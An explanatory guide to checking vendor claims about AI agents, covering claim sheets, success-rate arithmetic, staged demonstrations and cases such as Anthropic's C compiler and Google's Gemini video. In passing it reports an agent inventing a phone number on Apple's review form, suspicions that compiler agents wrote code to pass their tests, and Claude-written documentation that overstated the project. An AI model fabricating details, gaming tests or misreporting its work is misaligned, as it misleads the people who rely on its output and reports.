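# Verifying Vendor Claims About Autonomous AI Agents

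## What vendors claim about agents, and how a demonstration can mislead

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, software or a robot body. Companies sell agents to answer customer calls, write software, prepare office documents and do physical work. They support their claims with videos, stage shows, launch posts and test scores. Verifying such a claim means finding out whether the agent did what the vendor says, how often and under what conditions it can do it again, and how much of the work people did.

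Suppose a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived broken. A chatbot could explain the refund policy and leave the rest to staff. An agent that handles refunds looks up the order, confirms who the customer is, checks the policy, sends the money through the payment system and writes back to say so. A language model does the reading and writing, but it can't open an order database or move money on its own. It needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and retries. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the maker of the Claude models, treats the agent under test as the harness and model together, so a shop that buys the same model in a different harness is buying a different agent.

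The guide also separates the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. In the kettle example, the outcome is whether the right amount reached the right customer. A run can show no visible trouble and still have the wrong outcome. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, and checked the records at the end of every attempt. Many of the failed attempts ended cleanly, after the agent made valid changes to the records. Someone watching only the conversation could have taken them for successes.

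### The claims

Some claims describe the kind of work an agent does. According to Reuters (2026), when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026, it described the product as an agent that gathers material from a user's apps and files and turns it into finished spreadsheets, presentations and websites. A buyer can learn from this what the agent is for, but not how often its spreadsheets are correct.

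Other claims include a number, which makes them more useful. OpenAI (2026) introduced a customer service agent called Presence later that month and wrote that it "resolves 75% of inbound issues without human assistance". The figure covers only OpenAI's own English-language phone line, and the announcement does not define a resolved issue, so a caller who gives up and hangs up might count as one. Under the heading "Proven in leading enterprises", the announcement names three outside companies, but two are "exploring" uses and one is "testing" conversations in Japanese, which is weaker evidence than the heading suggests.

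### Why agents are harder to judge than chatbots

Anyone who knows the subject can read a chatbot's answer and judge it. An agent's run is harder to judge because it may take hours or days, and an early mistake carries forward. If the refund agent opens the wrong order at its second step, it can do every later step correctly and still refund the wrong person. Much of what matters also may not be visible in the result. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review, a process of about ten days. The app reached the App Store, and only the log, the step-by-step record of the run, showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form.

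Results also vary between runs of the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times on 15 models. Where possible, they turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's output. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. Likely causes include small rounding differences and the load on the vendor's servers, so a buyer who repeats a vendor's instructions word for word may get a different result.

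An agent's results also depend on its environment, meaning the computers, data and tools it works with. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares scores on a standard set of command-line tasks run on machines with different amounts of computing resources. The gap between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups was 6 percentage points, often more than the gap between leading models on such tests. This problem does not arise with question-and-answer tests, which score the model's text directly.

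Finally, a person may help the agent during a demonstration. In the app experiment, people stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attributed four of these interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one to the agent losing track of where its login details were. The researchers recorded the interventions, but a vendor that didn't could have presented the same run as fully autonomous.

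### Four ways a demonstration misleads

In a demonstration, a vendor publicly shows an agent at work in a video, stage show or livestream, or releases something the agent made. A demonstration can mislead viewers even when everything it shows is genuine.

Cherry-picking means showing real successes and leaving out the failures. For example, a vendor might film an agent making twelve refund attempts and post only the one that worked, and viewers couldn't tell from the clip that the other eleven had failed.

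A vendor can also arrange an easy environment. For example, a demonstration shop might have nine orders, no two customers with the same name, and a one-sentence refund policy. This becomes staging when viewers have reason to think the shop is ordinary. The choice of environment can make a large difference even among realistic tasks. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 81% of attempts at retail tasks and 50% of attempts at travel bookings. The company policy was 945 words long for retail and 3,684 for travel, and the travel tasks took about twice as many actions.

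A demonstration can also hide human help. *The agent selects the wrong kettle, and an employee corrects the order number while the camera is on the presenter.* An intervention is any human action during a run that helps, corrects, restarts or replaces the agent. With robots, it can go as far as a person steering the machine by remote control. Helping is often reasonable, but hiding the help keeps buyers from seeing that they will have to pay someone to do the same work.

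The last way to mislead is to overstate the result, which requires no trick during filming. *The agent drafts a refund for a manager to approve, and the caption reads "Refunds, now fully automated".* Vendors can mislabel whole products in the same way. The research firm Gartner (2026) calls the relabelling of conventional automation as agentic "agent washing", and warned that vendors promising fully autonomous supply chain planning before 2027 were overstating what was possible. In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did (Cyprus Mail, 2025). That estimate is now old and depends on where Gartner draws the line between an agent and an assistant.

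### Deception, enthusiasm and loose wording

A demonstration can mislead without being dishonest. An engineer who has watched a product fail all week may post the first good run out of delight. Executives tend to describe results as a little better than they are. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence but left users to decide whether the model met the definition. He presented this as his opinion, and nobody can show it to be wrong without an agreed test.

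Loose wording is harder to spot because it often comes with figures. ITPro's *Marc Benioff's agentic AI gambit is paying dividends* quotes the UK chief executive of the software company Salesforce as saying that, when the company used its own agents, 85% of conversations ended in "resolution without human intervention" and only 2% required human intervention. That leaves 13% of conversations unaccounted for. Those customers may have given up, or the two percentages may count different things. Nothing here suggests bad faith, but a buyer cannot plan staffing around these figures.

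Air AI, a company that sold business coaching and "conversational AI" to small firms, is a case at the other end. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued it in August 2025. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company deceptively advertised a product able to replace human customer service staff, promised large earnings, and rarely honoured its refund guarantee. Some customers lost as much as $250,000. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thought it might be the first consumer protection case over the marketing of agentic AI. The FTC later announced a settlement that included a ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment, of which the operators would pay $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. The case is a weak precedent for technical claims because most of the charges concerned earnings and refunds, and a settlement does not establish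 how well the software worked.

An advertisement can be deceptive under American law even if the advertiser did not intend to mislead. Under the standard the FTC restated in the Federal Register (2016), an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that would affect their decisions, and the agency considers the "net impression" of the whole advertisement. Leaving something out can be enough, according to the FTC's policy statement on deception. A checker can likewise ask what an ordinary viewer would conclude from a demonstration and whether that conclusion is true. Writing that a vendor *faked* something also makes a claim about what people at the company knew, which needs separate evidence.

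### The arithmetic of the best take

Cherry-picking works so well because a poor agent needs very few attempts to produce one good video. Let *p* be the chance that an agent succeeds on a single attempt at a task, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that one result has no effect on the next. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is what remains:

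pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The chance that every attempt succeeds is pass^k (read "pass hat k"):

pass^k = *p*^*k*

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row, so a vendor who films five attempts has about an 83% chance of getting at least one success to post. Even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding all five times.

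| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

Even the 30% agent looks respectable in the middle column. A viewer cannot tell it apart from the 99% agent by watching a single successful video unless the vendor also states how many takes were recorded.

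These formulas apply to a single task and can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many tasks. If an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half, its average success rate is 50%. Its chance of succeeding five times out of five on a randomly chosen task is also 50%, not the 3% given in the table. Real agents fall somewhere between this extreme and being equally reliable on every task. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at every task, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts overall. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of tasks, but it passed all 20 on 47.5%. Results for each type of task are therefore more useful to a buyer than the average, because some jobs may already be safe to hand over while others are hopeless.

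### Possible and reliable

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, to measure reliability in work such as customer service. Programmers had been using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which makes sense when an automatic test can pick out a good solution and throw the rest away. A customer service agent's failures can't be thrown away, because a refund sent to the wrong person has already gone. In the paper's simulated shop, GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, but its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight was only about 25%.

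Newer models do much better, but there is still a gap between how many tasks they solve at least once and how many they solve every time. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the smaller models that Li and colleagues tested, solved 89% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts and 11% in all 20. In programming, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports scores two to three times lower when all three attempts must succeed than when one success is enough.

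A single genuine success still proves that the task is possible for that agent in those conditions, and for some purposes that is the important fact. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their app four weeks before they published, because agents might soon submit apps in bulk. One run could not show how often the method works, but a spammer can submit a hundred apps and ignore the failures, so the relevant quantity for Apple was closer to pass@k.

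The shop with the refund agent is in the opposite position. At 1,000 refunds a day, a 90% success rate means 100 failures a day, and someone has to find them. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, with a person approving its work, and still be unacceptable on its own. In their customer service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Across 24 months of model releases, they found that overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. However, they used only two benchmarks, and reliability did improve moderately on the customer service one.

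### Who is checking

Buyers need to know how the agent will perform on their own cases, what its failures cost, and how much staff time it will still take. They can build a test from their own past cases, which nobody else has, but getting access to the agent may be harder. OpenAI offers Presence only to eligible enterprises, through deployments led by its own engineers and selected partners, so a prospective customer cannot simply sign up and try to break it.

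A journalist has the narrower task of finding out whether the public statement is true and the event happened as shown, usually quickly and from outside the company. When the start-up Cognition launched its programming agent Devin in March 2024, Gergely Orosz noted in *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* that the only evidence was videos and the accounts of people with access. Even then, journalists could check the headlines against the company's own announcement, which reported that Devin had a 13.86% success rate on a set of real software problems.

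Evaluators in universities, government institutes and independent testing groups want to know what an agent can do at its best and how it fails. They can often pay for access to the model, build their own harness and keep full logs, but their set-up may differ from the one in the vendor's video. Kapoor and colleagues ask developers for access before release and for legal protection, since probing a system for failures can break its terms of service. Evaluators still need the vendor's consent to see the vendor's logs or learn how many takes it discarded.

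## Turning a claim into statements that can be tested

Anyone checking a claim first has to decide what the claim is. A sentence such as "our agents built a working web shop in a weekend" covers what the agents made, what they started from, how much people helped and how long it took. Some of that may be true and the rest false, so a single verdict on the whole sentence will often be wrong about part of it.

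A claim sheet is a table in which the checker rewrites the vendor's sentence as separate statements and lists the evidence that would settle each one. The checker first copies the vendor's exact words, the date, and any limits given further down the page. Headlines and social media posts often change a claim, and the vendor should answer only for its own version.

The evaluator then writes a statement for each part listed below, specific enough that it could turn out false. For example, a test could refute "the agent sends the right amount to the right customer in at least 95 of last month's 100 refund requests", but not "the agent is good at refunds". Where the vendor gives no information, the evaluator writes "not stated", because a guess soon starts to look like something the vendor promised.

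| Part of the claim | Question | Evidence that would settle it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What exactly did the agent have to do? | The full instructions it received | Vendor |
| Starting materials | What code, data or earlier attempts did it begin with? | The files as they stood before the run | Vendor, or anyone if the project's history is public |
| Environment | Which harness, tools, machines and internet access did it have? | Settings and version numbers | Vendor |
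| Human help | What did people do before and during the run? | The log and a list of interventions | Vendor |
| Measure of success | What counted as success, and who judged it? | The scoring rule and the finished work | Anyone, if the vendor releases both |
| Success rate | How many attempts were there, and how many succeeded? | A list of every attempt, including abandoned ones | Vendor, or a buyer who runs a trial |
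| Cost and time | What do the figures include? | Bills, timestamps and staff hours | Vendor |
| Comparison | Better, faster or cheaper than what? | The same task done the other way under the same conditions | Whoever runs the comparison |

The measure of success needs the most care. Kapoor and colleagues advise evaluators to state which capability a test is meant to measure (the "construct") and what follows if the agent passes. A "working" web shop might be one whose pages load, one where customers can pay, or one that a company's own programmers could maintain for years. An agent can be able to build the first kind but not the last.

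### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, reported that 16 agents running the model Claude Opus 4.6 had written a new C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of model use. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three families of processor. It could also compile the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried.

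Carlini disclosed several limits in the same post. Building a program also requires an assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, and a linker, which joins the pieces together. The agents had begun writing both, but these were still buggy, and Anthropic's demonstration video used GCC's. On x86, the family of processors in most PCs, the new compiler also relied on GCC to compile part of the start-up code, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. He added that the compiler was not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one and that the programs it produced were slow.

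On a claim sheet, "can build Linux 6.9" becomes "the compiler can translate the kernel's C code, except for some x86 start-up code, and the result boots when GCC's assembler and linker complete the build."

**Human help.** Carlini described the agents as working "without active human intervention". Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the project's public front page, has one paragraph written by a human, according to which a person wrote test cases but never programmed interactively with the agents. But Carlini wrote that he put most of his effort into the tests and the set-up around the agents. He looked for good test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks to block such changes.

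Carlini's largest contribution came when the agents reached the kernel. All 16 kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting each other's work. He wrote a new test harness that used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files the agents' compiler had built. If it broke, the harness could switch more files to GCC to narrow down the cause. This let each agent work on a different bug.

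The statement "nobody wrote the compiler's code by hand" is consistent with these facts. "Nobody helped during the two weeks" is false, because an engineer worked out why the agents were stuck and got them moving again. InfoQ's headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*, includes the right qualification. The agents could also compare their compiler with GCC, a finished, trustworthy program. This matters to a buyer because a company that wants software nobody has written before won't have such a program to give its agents.

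Carlini called the project a "clean-room implementation", meaning that the agents had no internet access while they worked. Techzine's *Anthropic lets AI agents independently develop C compiler* objects that the model had almost certainly learned from existing C compilers during training, which is not what programmers normally mean by a clean room. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, says he thinks the agents effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, the compiler project to which Clang belongs, into another programming language. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that searches for a selection of the code's comments found no copies elsewhere. This is some evidence against word-for-word copying, but it doesn't show how much of the design came from older compilers. The agents may have had no internet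 access, as Carlini said, but the term "clean-room" needs qualifying.

The $20,000 covers use of the model but not Carlini's time or his attempts at the same task with earlier Claude models. One of those models had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't handle big projects. Carlini reported one finished project with Opus 4.6, so there is no success rate to check, and he didn't claim one. His stated aim was to find what models can "just barely achieve".

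People were most annoyed by the claim that the agents had done in two weeks what took human engineers 37 years. InfoQ quotes former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's reply that GCC already worked in 1987 and spent the following decades adapting to new languages and machines. He was right, but Carlini's post does not make that claim. It compares the bill with what it would have cost Carlini to write the compiler himself, and gives no figure for that cost.

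### What outsiders found

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler could not compile "hello world", the one-line program that beginners write first, using the example in the project's instructions. When the outside test *CCC vs GCC* (2026) appeared on 8 February, the complaint had 288 thumbs-up and more than 200 comments, many of them jokes.

The complaint was true, but the cause was minor. In *Fix #1*, the programmer figitaki (2026) traced it to a fixed list of folders where the compiler looked for standard files. The list covered GCC versions 10 to 14, but the newest Linux systems came with version 15 or later. Adding the new folders solved the problem on those systems. The bug refutes the claim "works on any current Linux machine" but has almost no bearing on whether the compiler can translate C. It also undermines the claim on the project's front page that the compiler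 needs no outside tools, because the compiler was using files from whatever copy of GCC was installed.

The kernel test in *CCC vs GCC* is also easy to misread. The new compiler compiled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the build then failed at linking with 40,784 errors. The tester had used the agents' own assembler, while Anthropic's video had used GCC's. The failure shows that the compiler could not build Linux with its own tools in that set-up, but Carlini had not claimed that it could. Testing his actual claim would require switching on the GCC assembler and linker, and the project's front page gives the commands.

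That page needs careful reading because Claude wrote nearly all of it. It describes the compiler as "a drop-in GCC replacement", which Carlini denies in his post. The human-written paragraph includes a warning that the documentation may contain false claims and that nobody has validated the code. A checker who quotes the page should note whether Claude or the human wrote the sentence.

The most informative outside test checked correctness. John Regehr (2026) leads the research group behind Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that find compiler bugs by generating random C programs. When another user ran them on the new compiler, it silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. This is compatible with Carlini's 99% pass rate, because the agents had spent two weeks working towards test suites and had never seen the random programs. When agents work towards a set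 of tests, their pass rate on those tests is weak evidence about anything else.

Regehr then asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix each bug he found. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool turned up no more mistranslations. Lattner had seen signs that the agents wrote code to pass their tests, and he expected the compiler to do badly outside them. Regehr's result counts against that prediction, because 11 small repairs would not have been enough to fix a compiler built entirely around its tests.

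However, both tools generate only valid programs, so they don't test whether a compiler rejects invalid ones, as programmers rely on it to do. Shape of Code found that Claude's C Compiler misses many errors, such as arithmetic on whole data structures or two variables with the same name in the same scope. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a mock-revolutionary review, ironically praises it for accepting mismatched types that GCC rejects.

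Claims about speed needed qualifying on both sides. In *CCC vs GCC*, a set of database operations took 10.3 seconds when GCC had compiled the database without optimisation, and 2 hours 6 minutes with the new compiler. The answers were correct, and the ratio of 737 is mostly due to a single query, which took about 98% of the two hours. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran timed a different program and found the new compiler's version 12% faster than unoptimised GCC's. Carlini's statement that the new compiler's output was slower than unoptimised GCC's is therefore too pessimistic for some programs.

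### Why enthusiasts and critics disagreed

*Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) describes two camps. One celebrated what autonomous agents could now do, and the other pointed out that C compilers are a solved problem with endless examples online. The paper's tests would not have settled this argument. For example, the two compilers gave identical results on awkward cases in decimal arithmetic, but Claude's used more instructions to add two numbers.

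Kapoor and colleagues attribute the split to different comparisons: enthusiasts compared the compiler with what agents could do before, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues found the same confusion over a web browser built by agents at the software company Cursor. Regehr held both views. He thought many programmers could not have written a compiler this capable in six months, but also that for people who work on production compilers it "isn't even a useful prototype".

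"Agents can write a large working program when they have excellent tests" and "the compiler is fit for professional use" belong in separate rows. The evidence supports the first statement, but the second is false, as Carlini said on the day he announced the compiler. A buyer probably cares about neither and wants to know whether agents could build the company's own software with ordinary tests and no existing program like GCC to check the results against, and one compiler is weak evidence for that.

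### Claims about the product and claims about the process

Outsiders could check so much because the compiler's code is public. They could not check the number of agents, the cost or the absence of hand-written code in the same way, because those claims are about how Anthropic built the compiler. The release included the project's history, which Lattner used to follow the agents' changes. But a history of code changes does not record everything a person typed to the agents, and according to Shape of Code, Anthropic did not release the prompts.

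This is awkward for buyers because a company that sells agents is selling the process, but the finished product may be the only part anyone can inspect.

A mathematical proof shows the difference most clearly. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company also released a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. According to Scientific American, such a check "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they say they found it, so the theorem is settled.

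OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof can't confirm either number, but outsiders can compare OpenAI's figures with one another. The agents reportedly wrote about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on the problem, or roughly 40 tokens per agent per second over the 88 hours. That is a believable speed for a language model, so the figures are consistent, but only OpenAI's logs could show that they are true.

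The claim sheet also shows what the figures cover. The 88 hours run from the launch of the first agents to the finished argument, and exclude the 17 hours that another model spent on the Lean version. During the 88 hours, staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. After some agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, staff moved others over from the remaining prize problems and gave them that solution. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine describes "autonomous AI agents under their direction", and a checker would want separate rows for "autonomous" and "under their direction".

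The cost figure is less precise. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put it in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI reported using 300 billion tokens on all the problems it tried. Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. By the same method, the tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. Neither figure is OpenAI's actual cost, because the company used an unreleased model and has not published what it costs to run.

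The proof can't settle the dispute over credit either. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations. In its own account, OpenAI wrote that it started after hearing rumours, which it later connected to the two men, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release. It also wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models.

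Mathematicians can compare the published proofs, but finding that the methods are similar would not show how the agents got theirs. OpenAI's training data and access records, together with the two mathematicians' dated drafts and prompts, would help establish that.

### A claim sheet for a customer service agent

Suppose a vendor advertises an agent called Tilda by saying "Tilda resolves 80% of tickets autonomously". (A ticket is one customer's request for help. This example and its figures are invented.) A buyer sends the vendor some questions and fills in the sheet with the answers. The buyer learns that the clothing shop where the vendor ran its pilot has most of the evidence, and so should ask to speak to the shop.

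| Part | Statement to test | Evidence, and who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tilda handles questions about deliveries, returns and refunds, in English | Rules for which tickets go to Tilda: vendor and shop |
| Starting materials | Tilda had the shop's help pages and a year of past tickets | Set-up files: vendor and shop |
| Environment | In June, at one shop, Tilda could look up orders and send refunds of up to $100 | Account permissions: shop |
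| Human help | Not stated | Log of staff approvals and corrections: vendor and shop |
| Measure of success | A ticket is "resolved" if it closes without going to staff | Reasons for closing, repeat contacts and refund records: shop |
| Success rate | 80% of the tickets that Tilda handled; total tickets not stated | Every ticket received in June: shop |
| Cost and time | $0.90 per resolved ticket; set-up work not stated | Invoices and staff hours: vendor and shop |
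| Comparison | Not stated | The same measures for June of the previous year: shop |

The shop agrees to share its records. It received 10,000 tickets in June and sent 1,500 of them straight to staff, so Tilda handled 8,500. Tilda passed 1,700 of those to staff and closed the other 6,800. The 80% is 6,800 divided by 8,500.

Of the 6,800 cases, 1,300 closed automatically because the customer stopped replying. In another 900, the customer wrote back about the same problem within a week. The refund and order records show that Tilda did the wrong thing in 300 more. In 600 of the remaining cases, an employee had approved the refund before it went out. Each row below applies one more condition than the row above it.

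| What "resolved autonomously" means | Tickets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without going to staff, out of the tickets Tilda handled | 6,800 of 8,500 | 80% |
| The same, out of all tickets | 6,800 of 10,000 | 68% |
| And the customer did not stop replying | 5,500 of 10,000 | 55% |
| And the customer did not come back within a week | 4,600 of 10,000 | 46% |
| And the records show the right outcome | 4,300 of 10,000 | 43% |
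| And no employee approved the refund | 3,700 of 10,000 | 37% |

The vendor's figure is accurate under its own definition, and the lowest figure is not necessarily the fairest. Some of the customers who stopped replying had probably got what they needed, and a shop may want an employee to approve refunds anyway. The buyer should choose the definition that fits the decision and write it into the contract, especially when paying per resolved ticket. At $0.90 each, this shop paid $6,120 for June under the vendor's definition, but would have paid $3,870 if the contract had counted only correct outcomes that lasted a week.

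To plan staffing, the buyer needs to know how many tickets still reach a person. An owner who relied on the 80% figure would keep enough staff for 2,000 tickets a month. In June, employees at the pilot shop handled 3,200 tickets themselves and approved refunds on at least 600 more, not counting any of the 900 customers who came back.

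## Inspecting a recorded or live demonstration

A buyer usually sees a video of an agent long before anyone will share records like those of Tilda's pilot shop. A checker can fill in some rows of a claim sheet from the video, and the vendor may fill in others if asked. The checks below start with those a checker can do alone and end with those that need the vendor's cooperation.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
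|---|---|---|
| Find the original footage and read the fine print | Edits and limits that the vendor admits | Anything the vendor left out |
| Look for cuts, changed speed and missing waiting time | Places where a failure or correction could be missing | What happened in the gaps, or in earlier takes |
| Compare the screen with the stated task | Steps that people did, or that nobody did | Work that happened out of shot |
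| Ask how many takes there were, who chose the task and whether the agent had practised on it | Selection and preparation | Whether the vendor's answers are true |
| Ask for the unedited recording and the log | Failures, waits and recorded interventions in that run | Other runs, and help that nobody recorded |

A repost often lacks the description under the original video, where vendors tend to put their disclaimers. News reports are a poor substitute for the original, even for basic facts. In May 2026, the robotics company Figure AI livestreamed its robots sorting packages. OODA Loop's *Figure AI's humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* placed the robots in a warehouse, while Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* placed them at the company's headquarters. Thousand Miles AI wrote in *Figure AI's 81-hour livestream* that Figure shut the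 demonstration down at 81 hours, but it ran for more than 200.

A cut may only skip a long wait, such as a 20-minute software installation, but it may also hide a mistake. The checker should note the time of each cut and ask the vendor what was removed. Clocks, progress bars and people moving in the background can reveal a change in playback speed. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, discusses a video of a robot putting earphones into their case. The robot looked at least three times slower than a person, but Rivière and Denain could not be sure because the playback speed kept changing.

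A reviewer can compare the screen with the task by listing the steps that the task requires and finding each one in the footage. Rivière and Denain did this with a robot at Berkeley that appeared to assemble an IKEA shelf. The robot positioned the planks, but a person did all the screwing, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip. With a refund agent, the reviewer would look for the payment itself rather than the message to the customer.

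Footage sometimes also contains hints that an agent practiced the demonstrated task beforehand. The robotics company Physical Intelligence filmed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested that the company had trained it on those particular locks. Such training is legitimate, but a buyer with different locks needs to know about it.

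An agent that fails most of the time can still produce one good video, so the number of takes matters a great deal, but it is almost never visible. It is worth asking the vendor for the number in writing. The vendor may answer falsely, but "we filmed it once" is a definite statement that a log or a former employee could later contradict. Refusing to share the log doesn't prove staging, since logs can contain customers' data or trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the checker should write "not shown" on the claim sheet and move on.

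### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023, Google published a video called "Hands-on with Gemini" to show off its new AI model. A person talked to the model and showed it things on camera, and it seemed to reply in real time. Google wrote in the video's description that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity".

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson looked into how Google had made the video. Google told Olson that it had used "still image frames from the footage" and typed prompts, which the voice in the video was reading aloud (Deseret News, 2023). According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google had explained the method in a blog post released alongside the video.

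Google disclosed a good deal, but it put the fullest account in a blog post, where the fewest viewers would look. The note under the video was accurate but misleading, because someone who read it would conclude that the model could hold this conversation more slowly. In fact, the model had neither heard speech nor watched video. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* rightly calls the video staged, because viewers had reason to think they were watching a live conversation. The blog post is evidence, however, that Google did not mean to keep the method secret.

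Google's defence shows why a claim needs splitting up. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, said the video was "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real. That supports the claim that the model produced longer versions of these answers, but not the claim that it followed what was happening on the table, because a person had picked the frames, and choosing the right moment to look is part of following a scene.

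Olson learned all of this from the fine print and Google's answers, which were free and took no technical skill to get. Examining the footage frame by frame would probably not have uncovered any of it.

### Meta's failure on stage

In a live demonstration, the vendor can't edit the footage or discard a bad take. At Meta's Connect event in September 2025, a cooking video creator wearing the company's smart glasses asked the glasses' assistant, Live AI, how to make a steak sauce. According to TweakTown, he was looking at an empty bowl when Live AI told him that he had already combined the base ingredients. Both he and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the Wi-Fi was at fault.

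Many viewers of Meta's AI demo thought they had heard a recording that started too early. A Reddit thread making this accusation received more than 3,700 points. *Meta's AI Demo Fails as Pre-Recorded Response Plays Before Actor Completes Action*, a summary shared by personjerry, repeated it as fact.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation. When the cook said "Hey Meta, start Live AI", Live AI started on every pair of the glasses in the building. According to Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures*, Meta had sent Live AI's traffic to a development server to isolate the demonstration, but the traffic from all the other glasses went there too and overwhelmed it. Futurism quotes Bosworth as saying this did not happen in rehearsal because there were fewer devices.

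The footage is consistent with either a recording or a live model. A recording would continue regardless of what was in the bowl, but a live model can also be wrong about what is in front of it. Bosworth's account explains why the problem appeared on the night and not in rehearsal, but it explains less well why the assistant responded as if the ingredients were already in the bowl. The overloaded server may have been working without an up-to-date image, but that is a guess. Bosworth's account is more believable because he was admitting to a blunder and contradicting Zuckerberg, although admitting to a recording would have been far more embarrassing.

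The evidence therefore supports the claim that the demonstration failed but doesn't prove that Meta played a recording. The server's logs could show whether it did. Asking an unplanned question during the demonstration, such as whether the spoon on the table was wooden or metal, would have helped because a recording couldn't have answered it.

Bosworth also called it a "demo fail, not a product fail". That is fair about the server, since ordinary customers don't all share one development machine. But even a successful demonstration would have run on that special set-up. And if one person's voice can start the assistant on everyone else's glasses, customers in a crowded room may have the same trouble.

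### Figure's livestream

Scott Walter, a co-founder of Deneb Robotics, argued in May 2026 that humanoid robots would have "limited utility" until they could work an eight-hour shift without human help. According to RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026), Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, replied, "We already do this every day at Figure," and promised a livestream for the next day.

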